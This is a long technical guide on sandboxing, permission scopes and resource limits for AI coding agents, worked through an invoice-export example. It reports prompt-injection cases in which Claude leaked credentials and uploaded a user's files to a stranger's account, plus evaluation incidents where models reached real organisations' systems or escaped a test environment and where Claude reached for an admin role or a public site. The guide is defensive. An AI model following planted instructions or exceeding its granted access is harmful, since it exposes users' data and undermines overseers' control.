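Java itself has since moved partly in this direction. In *JEP draft*, a proposal from Java's designers, Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023) describe a counter that should always be even but that any library could make odd through reflection. They write that ruling this out would require analysing every class in the program, which is not practical. They propose blocking such features by default and letting only the application's developer re-enable them, through settings that Java reads when it starts.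 A reviewer can then check those settings to see which libraries could access private data. The change is gradual, and Inside Java Newscast's *Java 26 Warns of Deep Reflection* describes a stage at which Java warns about some uses before it forbids them. Ordinary Java code can still open files by name, and Pressler and colleagues leave file protection to the operating system.

### One property of the invoice export

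For the invoice export, the company might require that invoice data be sent only to the spreadsheet. Suppose the agent writes the export in Joe-E, and the code receives access only to the invoice folder, the exchange-rate service and the spreadsheet. Data can then get out through the connection to the service or through the spreadsheet. The reviewer needs to find all the code that could hold both invoice data and access to either the service or the spreadsheet.

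In the obvious design, the code that converts amounts requests a rate from the service for each invoice in a foreign currency. That code has access to both the invoices and the connection, so it has to be read, along with any code it passes both to. Even a version that is not malicious breaks the property slightly, because a request for the dollar rate for 3 March reveals to the service that the company probably has a dollar invoice from that day.

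A better design fetches the rates first. A short starting component gives the connection to a rate fetcher, which downloads the month's rates for every currency and returns them as a table. The starting component then discards the fetcher and the connection, opens the invoice folder, and passes the invoices and the table to the rest of the program. Because the fetcher never has access to an invoice and the code that handles invoices never has a connection, a reviewer can check this property without reading either one.

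A hostile fetcher could still do harm in one way, by returning an object that looks like a table but has the connection hidden inside, so that every lookup sends a message to the service. The starter can prevent this by accepting only a plain table of unchangeable data, a property the Joe-E verifier can check. Languages that track capabilities in their types offer a similar guarantee. *LACUNA* (2026) applies it to AI-generated code, so that the code's results cannot carry a capability out of the region where the code was allowed to use it.

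The spreadsheet could also leak data, because some spreadsheet programs support formulas that contact a web address. A formula with a client's name in the address could send that name out when the bookkeeper opens the file. The code that arranges the rows should therefore have access only to a small wrapper that writes text and numbers to the file and rejects formulas.

The reviewer now has to read only the starter, the wrapper and the table definition. If these total 200 lines, a careful review takes about an hour, compared with 15 hours for the whole export at the same speed.

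That estimate leaves out the package that the agent installed for writing spreadsheets. If the package is ordinary Java, the verifier will reject it. If the company allows it anyway, its code becomes part of the trusted base and may be far longer than the export code. The company could instead write a comma-separated text file, which any spreadsheet program can open, or run the package as a separate program inside a boundary that the operating system enforces.

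## Choosing the boundary that holds the code

If the spreadsheet package fails Joe-E's checks, the company can still run it inside a boundary that works however the package is written. The agent's session needs this kind of boundary too, because an agent runs shell commands, compilers and other people's tools. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users in which fewer than 40% ran their agent in a sandbox.

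Boundaries differ mainly in how they deal with the kernel, the core of an operating system. To open a file or contact another computer, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. Prasakis divides boundaries into those that share the computer's own kernel, those that give the code a separate kernel, and those that a language runtime enforces.

### Rules on a process

The simplest boundary is a set of rules that the kernel applies to a running program and every program it starts. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the disk and network, Landlock limits which folders and ports it may use, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervising program that checks finer details, such as whether a connection goes to an approved host.

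The kernel can apply different rules to different folders and ports, but it applies the same rules to everything in a process. If the export loads the spreadsheet package into its own process, the package gets all of the export's access. A single mechanism may also leave gaps. According to *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025), Landlock does not block UDP, one of the two main protocols for sending data over the internet, so seccomp has to.

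These rules hold only if the computer's kernel is sound, and a kernel is a very large program. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats their tool addresses. They recommend a virtual machine for services that run hostile code from many customers.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files it needs and uses kernel features to isolate it from the rest of the computer. An ordinary container still sends its system calls to the computer's kernel. gVisor, a container system from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the computer's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts: Sentry handles most system calls itself, and Gofer passes on requests for files. The paper rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's because the computer's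 kernel still handles some calls.

A virtual machine has its own operating system, including its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor isolates it from the host computer. The code inside can use only the folders and network connections that the host shares with it. The host can restrict each of those, but it can't easily distinguish between the programs inside. MicroVMs are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker microVMs.

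These categories are only a rough guide to strength. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested how many of 14 features that past attacks had relied on could be reached by code inside three microVM products, gVisor and an ordinary container. The code could reach 5 in gVisor, 11 in the ordinary container, and 7, 11 and 12 in the microVMs. The counts don't prove that gVisor is safer, because code can't necessarily exploit every feature it can reach, and in a microVM the feature may belong to the microVM's own kernel.

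The products also differed in how quickly they adopted new versions of the isolation software they were built on. Some had no delay, while one was more than 471 days behind, so a team that chooses a boundary is also trusting whoever updates it.

### Language runtimes

A language runtime is the software that executes programs in a particular language or format. WebAssembly is one such format, and compilers for many languages can produce it. A WebAssembly program can access only one block of memory, and it can affect the outside world only by calling functions that the surrounding program supplies. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes how WASI, a standard set of such functions, can follow the principle of least privilege. A JavaScript isolate works similarly, with its own memory inside a shared JavaScript engine.

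Of the four, a runtime can control access most precisely. The company could give the export a single function that returns the exchange rate for a given date, instead of a network connection. But a flaw in the runtime or any function it supplies could expose whatever the surrounding process can access. *Type-Checked Compliance* overstates the protection by promising "bulletproof isolation". A runtime also suits a finished component better than a working session, because most compilers and package installers are designed for an ordinary operating system.

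| Boundary | What it can tell apart | Reported start-up | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | Folders, ports, types of system call, and hosts if a supervisor checks them | 6–30 ms | The computer's kernel and any supervisor |
| gVisor container | The container's files and network connections | 100–200 ms | gVisor and the parts of the kernel it still uses |
| MicroVM | Shared folders and network connections | 100–125 ms | The hypervisor and the software that shares folders and connections |
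| Language runtime | Individual functions | Under 1 ms | The runtime and every function it supplies |

### What the boundary costs

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng and from *Agent Runtime Isolation*, a less reliable secondary comparison and the only source for the runtime figure. Their figures for ordinary containers differ widely, at 300 ms and 10 to 50 ms. Published figures may also leave out much of the wait. The Code, a newsletter, found in August 2026 that one microVM sandbox took 610 ms to become usable, about four times the 150 ms claimed for starting the bare machine.

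These differences matter when every command gets a new sandbox. At 30 commands a minute, a 6 ms start adds about a fifth of a second to each minute of work, and a 610 ms start adds about 18 seconds. A virtual machine that starts once and lasts for the whole session adds only 610 ms, a negligible delay.

Strict limits can do far more harm by hindering the agent than by adding start-up time. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on the same 89 tasks with and without such limits. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could contact only addresses on a fixed list, and could write only to a small part of the disk. These restrictions lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised its running cost, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

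Seven of the tasks were impossible under that policy, which accounts for part of the loss. The agents also weren't told the limits and discovered them only when something failed. Telling them in advance might avoid some of the wasted work, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company chose a different boundary for each of three products.

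On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code never runs on the user's computer, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. The drawbacks are that Claude can't access the user's own file system and that the container's files last only for that session.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs the files and tools there. The first version could read files freely but asked for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and judge its risk.

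Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many prompts. It added an optional process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can write to the project's workspace but have no network access by default, and most run without an approval prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that approval prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show whether fewer harmful actions got through.

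Claude Cowork does general office work, and its typical user can't judge a command that finds and deletes files. Anthropic concluded that such users needed a fixed limit that was always on. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that can access a folder the user chooses and Claude's own settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. The user's stored passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine.

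At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable and left Claude unable to help fix it. Anthropic moved the agent's main control program outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software on the computer. These now run like any other program the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they can reach.

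Customers' security teams had a different complaint, which was that they couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Many companies install software that watches employees' computers for suspicious activity, but the virtual machine appears to that software as a single process. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

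It is reasonable to choose a boundary based on the user's expertise, but expertise protected developers less than Anthropic first expected. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that hid a harmful instruction among routine steps. Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have prevented this.

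Anthropic also reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor were dependable, but a network proxy it had written itself failed. This is a good reason to build a boundary mostly from widely used parts and to review the custom parts most closely.

### How OpenAI's Codex compares

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses similar mechanisms. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it relies on Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, and a separate sandbox on Windows. By default, commands can write only to the workspace and can't use the network.

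Codex can also work in a container in OpenAI's cloud. During each task's setup, the container can go online to install packages and can use stored secrets. It then deletes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. For the invoice export, the company could install the spreadsheet package during setup instead of leaving the network open for the whole session.

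OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on, according to Anthropic's current documentation, and on Windows it works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment. When it's on, it covers shell commands but not Claude's built-in file tools or local connectors. The file tools follow separate permission rules, and the connectors run with the user's full access.

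Both products allow exceptions. Codex can ask to act outside its sandbox, and Claude Code can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, sometimes without a new prompt. An organisation can disable these exceptions or decide who handles them. OpenAI (2026) requires its staff to use Codex in sandboxed modes and has a second AI agent review many requests to act outside the sandbox.

### Choosing a boundary for a particular job

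A team should first ask who wrote the code. Process rules may be enough for code that the team's own agent wrote under supervision, but code from strangers needs a separate kernel. Most agent sessions include some code from strangers, because installing a package can run code that nobody on the team has seen.

The choice of boundary should also depend on what data is on the same computer. Process sandboxes often let commands read most of the disk by default, whereas a virtual machine starts with no access to the host's files. If the computer holds payroll files, running the code in a virtual machine or on a different computer is safer than relying on a list of forbidden folders, because the list might omit one.

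Process rules suit work that has to touch the developer's machine, such as testing a program against a database that runs there, because they can limit the agent to the parts it needs. If the agent needs only a copy of the source code, the team can move the whole session elsewhere and keep the developer's machine out of reach.

The team also has to decide who will handle requests for more access. If a developer is present and can judge a request, the boundary can allow exceptions. If the user can't judge it, or the agent works overnight, the boundary should block the access, even if the task fails. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends enclosing the whole agent, not just its shell commands, in a container, a virtual machine or a process sandbox.

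The team should also check whether the boundary will still exist in production, since a sandbox built into a coding tool covers only the coding session. Containers and microVMs can cover both the session and the finished program on a server. Agent Sandbox's *Firecracker Sandbox*, for example, runs a microVM under software that many companies already use to manage containers. A WebAssembly component needs a suitable runtime wherever it runs. On Linux, a program can apply Landlock rules to itself at start-up. If it does, reviewers must read the code that applies the rules, because an agent could weaken or delete it in a later change.

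For the invoice export, the agent can test with made-up invoices and needs nothing else from the host, so a virtual machine or a cloud container suits the session. The finished program needs a fixed boundary because it runs on the bookkeeper's laptop, near the payroll files, and the bookkeeper can't be expected to judge technical requests.

The company could run the rate fetcher and the invoice code as separate processes to keep the fetcher away from the invoices, as in the Joe-E design. The invoice process would include the spreadsheet package and have no network access. Wang and Zheng's tool supports this on Linux, with separate rules for each process. Another operating system would need a different mechanism or a small virtual machine.

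Nobody would then have to read the package to know that it can't send invoices over the network itself. Formulas in the spreadsheet could still leak data, because the spreadsheet program runs outside the boundary. A small, trusted program would therefore have to check the finished file for formulas.

### Checking that the boundary exists

A boundary can be missing even when everyone involved believes it is there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests, the test machines were online, and neither company knew. Claude models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

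Anthropic's fuller account in September 2026 covers four incidents. The fourth happened in January, but nobody found it until August. Anthropic blames the models' behaviour as well as the configuration, but believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had really been isolated.

That July, OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A stronger boundary might have prevented OpenAI's failure, but it would not have helped Anthropic if the same misconfiguration had left that boundary open to the internet.

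In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming there is no connection. Such an instruction may influence the model, but it doesn't prevent the model from connecting.

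The easiest precaution is to have work stop when the boundary is missing. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a required package is missing. The "failIfUnavailable" setting makes it exit instead. Wang and Zheng's tool won't run if the Linux kernel is too old to enforce its rules.

A sandbox can start without the intended limits. Anthropic's standalone sandbox, for example, starts with built-in limits if the user's settings file is missing. Somebody has to test the limits from inside, using actions that should succeed as well as actions that should fail. If the network is down, every forbidden connection fails and the boundary appears to work. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions, and all ten gave the expected result. Davidovich and colleagues ran such checks before every trial and stopped if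 any restriction was inactive.

The test also has to run where the code will run. Commands that a user types into Claude Code usually run outside its sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program inside Codex's sandbox. If the agent can also use file tools or connectors, those need separate tests, because a shell command tests only the limits on shell commands.

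For the invoice export, the company could put a dummy invoice in the permitted folder and a dummy payroll file outside it. The invoice process should be able to read the invoice but not the payroll file, and should fail to connect to a test server that the company controls. The rate fetcher should be able to reach the exchange-rate service but not the test server or the dummy invoice. The company should run these checks on the bookkeeper's laptop, and again whenever the export, the operating system or the boundary's settings change. It should treat an unclear result as a failure.

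Checks like these cover only the routes somebody thought to test, so the company should also log the export's network connections and review the log. Anthropic believes it would have found its own mistake sooner if it had checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored its test logs as they came in.

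## Granting access to files, networks and credentials

A boundary can only enforce the limits it is given, so the company still has to write a permission scope, which lists what a piece of code may use, such as one folder or one network host. The safest way to write one is to start with no access and add resources one at a time, each only if someone can explain why the task needs it.

The writer should also decide separately whether the code may read, change or delete each resource. Anthropic's Cowork offers three modes of folder access: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The last mode suits a folder where Claude has to add files but a missing file would be hard to replace. The folder still needs a backup, because code that can overwrite a file can destroy its contents.

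Each grant also needs an expiry, because people rarely remove access that causes no visible trouble. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed.

The finished invoice export might have this scope, with the rate fetcher and the invoice converter as separate programs:

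| Resource | Access | Reason | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-rate service | Fetcher may contact it | Foreign invoices need rates | End of the fetcher's run |
| Rates file | Fetcher writes, converter reads | Passes the rates to the converter | End of each program's run |
| Invoice folder | Converter reads | These are the invoices to convert | End of the converter's run |
| Spreadsheet | Converter writes | This is the result | End of the converter's run |

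### The same export, two grants

Suppose the agent writes the export in TypeScript for Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a program can't use files, the network or environment variables (named settings that often hold passwords) unless the person who starts it grants access. All code on one thread shares the same permissions, so the fetcher has to be a separate program to have different permissions.

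On the bookkeeper's laptop, two commands run the export:

```
deno run --no-prompt --cached-only --allow-net=rates.example:443 --allow-write=rates.json fetch.ts

deno run --no-prompt --cached-only --allow-read=invoices,rates.json --allow-write=export.xlsx convert.ts
```

The fetcher can contact one host and write one file. The converter can read the invoices and the rates and write the spreadsheet, but has no network access. With "--no-prompt", a forbidden action fails instead of showing the bookkeeper a permission prompt.

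The "--cached-only" flag stops both programs from downloading more code while they run. Without it, a program with no network permission could still load code from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and from several other public sites. Deno allows those sites by default because its developers don't expect programs to be able to leak data through the addresses they request there.

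The agent's session needs a different grant:

```
deno install

deno test --no-prompt --cached-only --allow-read=samples --allow-write=test-output
```

The first command downloads the project's packages. The second runs the tests on made-up invoices and stored exchange rates, so it needs neither the real invoices nor the network.

These flags limit only the code that Deno runs. The agent edits files and types commands outside Deno, and it could start a program with "--allow-all", which removes every limit. The session's virtual machine therefore has to control the agent's own access. It should contain a copy of the source code that the agent may read, change and delete, and it should allow connections to npm during installation. Deleting the virtual machine ends this access. The flags are still useful in the session, because when a test fails for lack of a permission, the company learns which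 one is missing before the bookkeeper encounters the problem.

Deno's write permission also covers deleting, so the converter could delete the spreadsheet but not an invoice. Deno has no flag to make permissions expire, so they last until the program ends or gives them up. A reviewer who relies on a program to give up access has to read the code that does it.

Node.js, which is older and more widely used than Deno, would restrict the export less. It can limit file access by path, but Node.js' *Permissions* shows network access only as on or off, so once it is on, the fetcher could contact any address. The Node.js developers call the system a "seat belt" for trusted code and warn that malicious code can bypass it. Deno's developers promise stronger protection, but they also recommend adding an operating-system sandbox or a virtual machine for untrusted code.

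### Short rules that grant almost everything

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs from their text. Python, Node.js and the command shell are all interpreters, and permission to run one is permission to run any program someone can write for it. In Claude Code, the rule "Bash(python:*)" lets the agent run any command that begins with "python" without asking. A Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so the rule is less restrictive than it looks.

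Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and "another 43%" had interpreter rules that are nearly as broad in practice. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had granted access this broad; in the second, about 24% of all active users had.

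Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions, so it had a reason to show that handwritten rules work badly. But the figures describe people's actual settings, which makes them harder to dismiss than opinions in a survey. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because commands that matched them would skip the classifier. Those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

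A rule that lets an agent run an interpreter can do more or less harm depending on what the interpreter can reach. In a virtual machine that holds only source code and made-up invoices, the rule adds little risk. On a developer's own computer with no sandbox, it gives the agent nearly all of the developer's access.

Deno's "--allow-run" flag lets a program start other programs. These don't inherit the first program's limits, so Deno warns that the flag "essentially invalidates the Deno security sandbox". Permitting a single named program is safer, but only if that program can't start others and the code that runs it can't overwrite it.

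A rule that lets an agent run only the project's test command can still let it run any code, because the agent writes the tests. The company has to limit what the tests can reach when they run, since rewording the rule won't fix this.

File rules can also cover more than they seem to. Node.js ignores everything after an asterisk, so a rule that appears to permit only the JavaScript files in a folder permits every file there. Deno and Node.js follow symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file or folder elsewhere. If the invoice folder contained a link to the payroll folder, the converter could read the payroll files, although its scope doesn't include them. The company should look for such links before it grants access to the folder.

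A role's name may not show how much access it grants. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Anyone approving a role should look up its permissions.

### A network host is more than a destination

Even a network rule that allows only one host permits every function that host offers. Anthropic learned this when a third party disclosed a flaw in Cowork. Cowork's virtual machine must be able to contact Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, but the API also stores files for anyone with an Anthropic account.

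In the disclosed case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them, uploading other files from the folder to a stranger's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the upload went through because the proxy that enforced the allowlist checked only the destination, which was approved.

Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, where it had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could connect to. Cowork's allowlist included the API because Cowork needed it to run Claude, but that entry also allowed file storage in any customer's account.

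Anthropic couldn't remove the host, so it restricted the requests. A second proxy now intercepts traffic to the API and accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, a temporary credential issued to that virtual machine, so requests that use someone else's key are rejected. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. The system's security now also depends on the new proxy.

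For the invoice export, the company should find out what else the exchange-rate service does. If customers can also save notes there, a program with access to the host could store data in somebody else's account. The fetcher has no invoices to send, which limits the harm. If one program had to handle both the invoices and the connection, the company could put a proxy in front of the service that accepts only requests for a month's rates.

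Sites where anyone can publish need particular care, because the same host may hold both a team's private files and public pages. In another incident that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that too, but a rule that permitted the site by name would have allowed it.

### The confused deputy

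The Cowork flaw is an example of a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder and which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a program tricked into using its permissions for someone else.

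In the Cowork case, Claude was the deputy. The stranger couldn't read the user's files, but Claude could, and it used that access on the stranger's instructions. Checking the permissions one by one would not have revealed the problem, because Claude was allowed to read the folder and to contact the API.

Capabilities address the problem by requiring whoever requests an action to supply the authority for it. Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, as the command shell can do for "cat", and the user could not have opened the billing file. Cowork's session token partly applies this idea, since uploads can now go only to the session's own account. Claude could still follow a stranger's instructions in other ways, such as damaging files in the folder.

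The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns of the same problem in agents that review pull requests automatically. These agents read text from outsiders while holding an organisation's secrets. OWASP advises giving each agent only the credentials its job requires, so a review agent should not have the keys for releasing software.

### Keeping credentials outside the boundary

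A credential, such as a password, key or token, often grants far more access than one task needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository. An older type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The task needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

In one reported attack, instructions in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but it would have been useless if the agent's next task was to repair code. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and grant only specified permissions on specified repositories, so a trusted program outside the agent could request a new token for each task.

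It's safer still if the code never holds the credential. Cowork's virtual machine receives only its session token, which Anthropic says can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. If the exchange-rate service requires a key, the company could have a proxy outside the boundary add it to each request. The fetcher could then use the service but couldn't copy the key. It could still misuse the service, for example by making thousands of paid requests, so the proxy also has to limit requests.

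Storing a key in an environment variable gives it weaker protection. Deno can restrict a program to reading one named variable, but a program that can read the key can also pass it on.

### Installing packages and building the program

Installing packages needs its own permission because it requires network access that the finished program doesn't, and because it can run code that nobody has read. Deno doesn't run npm's post-install scripts unless the user adds "--allow-scripts". These scripts then run as separate programs, without the limits that Deno places on the project's own code.

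The company should therefore install packages in a step that has no access to real invoices or to credentials for anything else. The step needs to download from npm and write to the package folder. It should have no npm account key, because it doesn't need to publish packages. OWASP adds that AI tools sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names, so the company should check that a package is genuine before allowing its installation.

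Build scripts turn source code into a finished program, and they often run automatically on a machine with more access than the agent had. OWASP recommends reviewing every change to them as security-critical. If an agent adds a download to the invoice export's build script, that line could run later with the company's release keys, even though the agent's session had no access to them. The build should be able to read the source code and installed packages and write the finished program, but have no network access. If it can't work offline, somebody should find out what it downloads and move that to the installation step.

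### Narrow scopes and broken tasks

Narrow scopes cause some tasks to fail. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 agents under strict limits and found lower success and higher costs. Restrictions blocked at least one action in about a third of the runs they could check, and most of those runs hit a network restriction. The agents rarely gave up early. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, nearly all of the extra cost came from building substitutes for tools or data that the agents couldn't get.

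A team can predict much of this loss. On 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the limits, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On another 32 tasks, that solution failed but a different one was possible, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before giving an agent a task, the company could run the accounting program's existing build and tests under the planned limits and correct the limits if either fails.

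Writing a scope for every task takes time, so researchers have tried to have models do it. *Progent* (2025) gives a model the user's request, has it set permissions for each tool, and lets it propose updates as the work proceeds. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often such predictions are right. Two models read descriptions of 100 office tasks at an invented company and chose from 15 permissions:

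| Model | Tasks with unneeded access | Tasks missing needed access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| A smaller model trained for the job | 23% | 21% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for deployment that included leaving fewer than 10% of tasks without access they needed. Neither model met the full standard at any setting tested. Limiting access by task still removed far more risk than limiting it by department. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the access, weighted by how dangerous it was, and adding the smaller model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. Both figures include access the system removed by mistake.

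Results for coding agents are similar. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests models on writing file permissions for 120 command-line tasks. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarises the results as showing that leading models both withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access.

A policy can also look correct but omit a condition. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined general access policies that a model had written from plain-language rules. When a rule depended on who owned something, 60% of the policies left that condition out. A rule about "the assigned nurse", for instance, could become a rule about every nurse. A model can usefully draft a scope, but a person should compare it with the task.

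*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds unneeded access by experiment. The tool reads a repository's instruction files for coding agents and lists the permissions those instructions call for. It has the agent do a task with all of the permissions, then repeat it with one removed. If the results pass the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. The tool flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

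The company could check the invoice export's scope in the same way, by removing one grant at a time and rerunning the tests. Removing a grant changes nothing if another one covers the same file, so Shi and colleagues first confirm that the access is gone. The tests also have to cover rare cases. If the export reads a folder of credit notes only in December, a test with March invoices will make that access look unnecessary.

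Node.js has an audit mode that reports what its limits would have blocked without blocking it, and Deno can log every permission a program uses. Both help to find missing grants. But the code may have tried to do things it shouldn't, so each permission added from a log still needs a reason based on the task.

Some teams may prefer to leave the scope open and decide each case as it arises. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules with people who weren't software professionals, using everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". For 114 of 140 rules they chose "ask", which only postpones the decision. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included. Developers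 might write firmer rules.

Parkinson and colleagues propose temporary exceptions instead. An agent would start with little access and get more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each exception would use up part of a budget, and more powerful access would use up more. When the budget ran out, the owner would get one combined request instead of many separate ones, and repeated legitimate requests would prompt the owner to consider a permanent change. Nobody has tested yet whether this works in practice.

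The company can already apply the last part by hand. If the export fails in December because it can't read the credit notes, someone should grant read access to that folder alone and record the reason. Granting access to the whole disk would also fix the export but would expose the payroll files every month from then on.

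## Limiting time, memory and spending

The invoice export's scope lets the fetcher contact one exchange-rate service, but it doesn't limit how often. A faulty retry loop could send a million requests, and the company would have to pay for them if the service charges per request. The converter has no network access, but it could still fill the laptop's memory or disk and leave the bookkeeper unable to work. So the scope must also state how much of each resource the code may use.

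No check made in advance can fully replace such limits. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose a checker could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Systems therefore either measure what a program uses while it runs, or accept only programs simple enough for a checker to limit in advance how much they will use.

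### Metering a program while it runs

On Linux the usual meter is a control group, which Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, describes as a way to organise processes in a hierarchy and distribute resources among them. A trusted program creates the group, writes the limits into a few small files and starts the code inside the group. Any process that the code starts joins the same group, so the code can't get more by splitting itself up. The converter's limits might look like this:

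```
cpu.max       50000 100000
memory.high   400M
memory.max    600M
pids.max      50
```

The first line allows 50,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, or half of one processor. Once the group has used its share, it waits for the next period. If the group uses more than 400 MB of memory, the kernel slows it down and tries to reclaim some. If the group reaches 600 MB and the kernel can't free any, the kernel kills a process in the group. The last line allows 50 processes and threads, and any attempt to start another fails.

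The processor limit only slows a program down, so an endless loop would continue at half speed forever. The trusted program must therefore also set a deadline, after which it either kills the whole group or freezes it. Freezing halts every process but keeps its memory so that the work can resume.

Choosing a memory limit is much harder for a working agent than for a finished program. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks. The agent's own software used a steady 185 MB or so, but running tests and installing packages caused bursts of memory use that lasted a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A limit near the average would have killed that run during ordinary work, and a limit at the peak would have left over 90% of the reserved memory idle on average.

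Killing an agent also destroys the context its model has built up, and a new attempt may take a different route. For these reasons, Zheng and colleagues prefer slowing or freezing an agent to killing it. They replayed the memory use of three runs on a system with too little memory for all of them. Without their controls, the kernel killed one. When they slowed the two less urgent runs, all three finished, and the urgent one took only 2.8% longer. Because the runs were recordings, the test couldn't show how live agents would respond to being slowed.

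WebAssembly allows finer metering because the runtime can add checks to the code it executes. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two kinds of metering in this widely used runtime. In one, called fuel, the surrounding program gives the code a number of units, say 10,000, and most instructions use up one. When the fuel runs out, the runtime interrupts the code. The same code with the same input and fuel normally stops at exactly the same place, so a test on the developer's machine is a good guide to what will happen on the bookkeeper's laptop.

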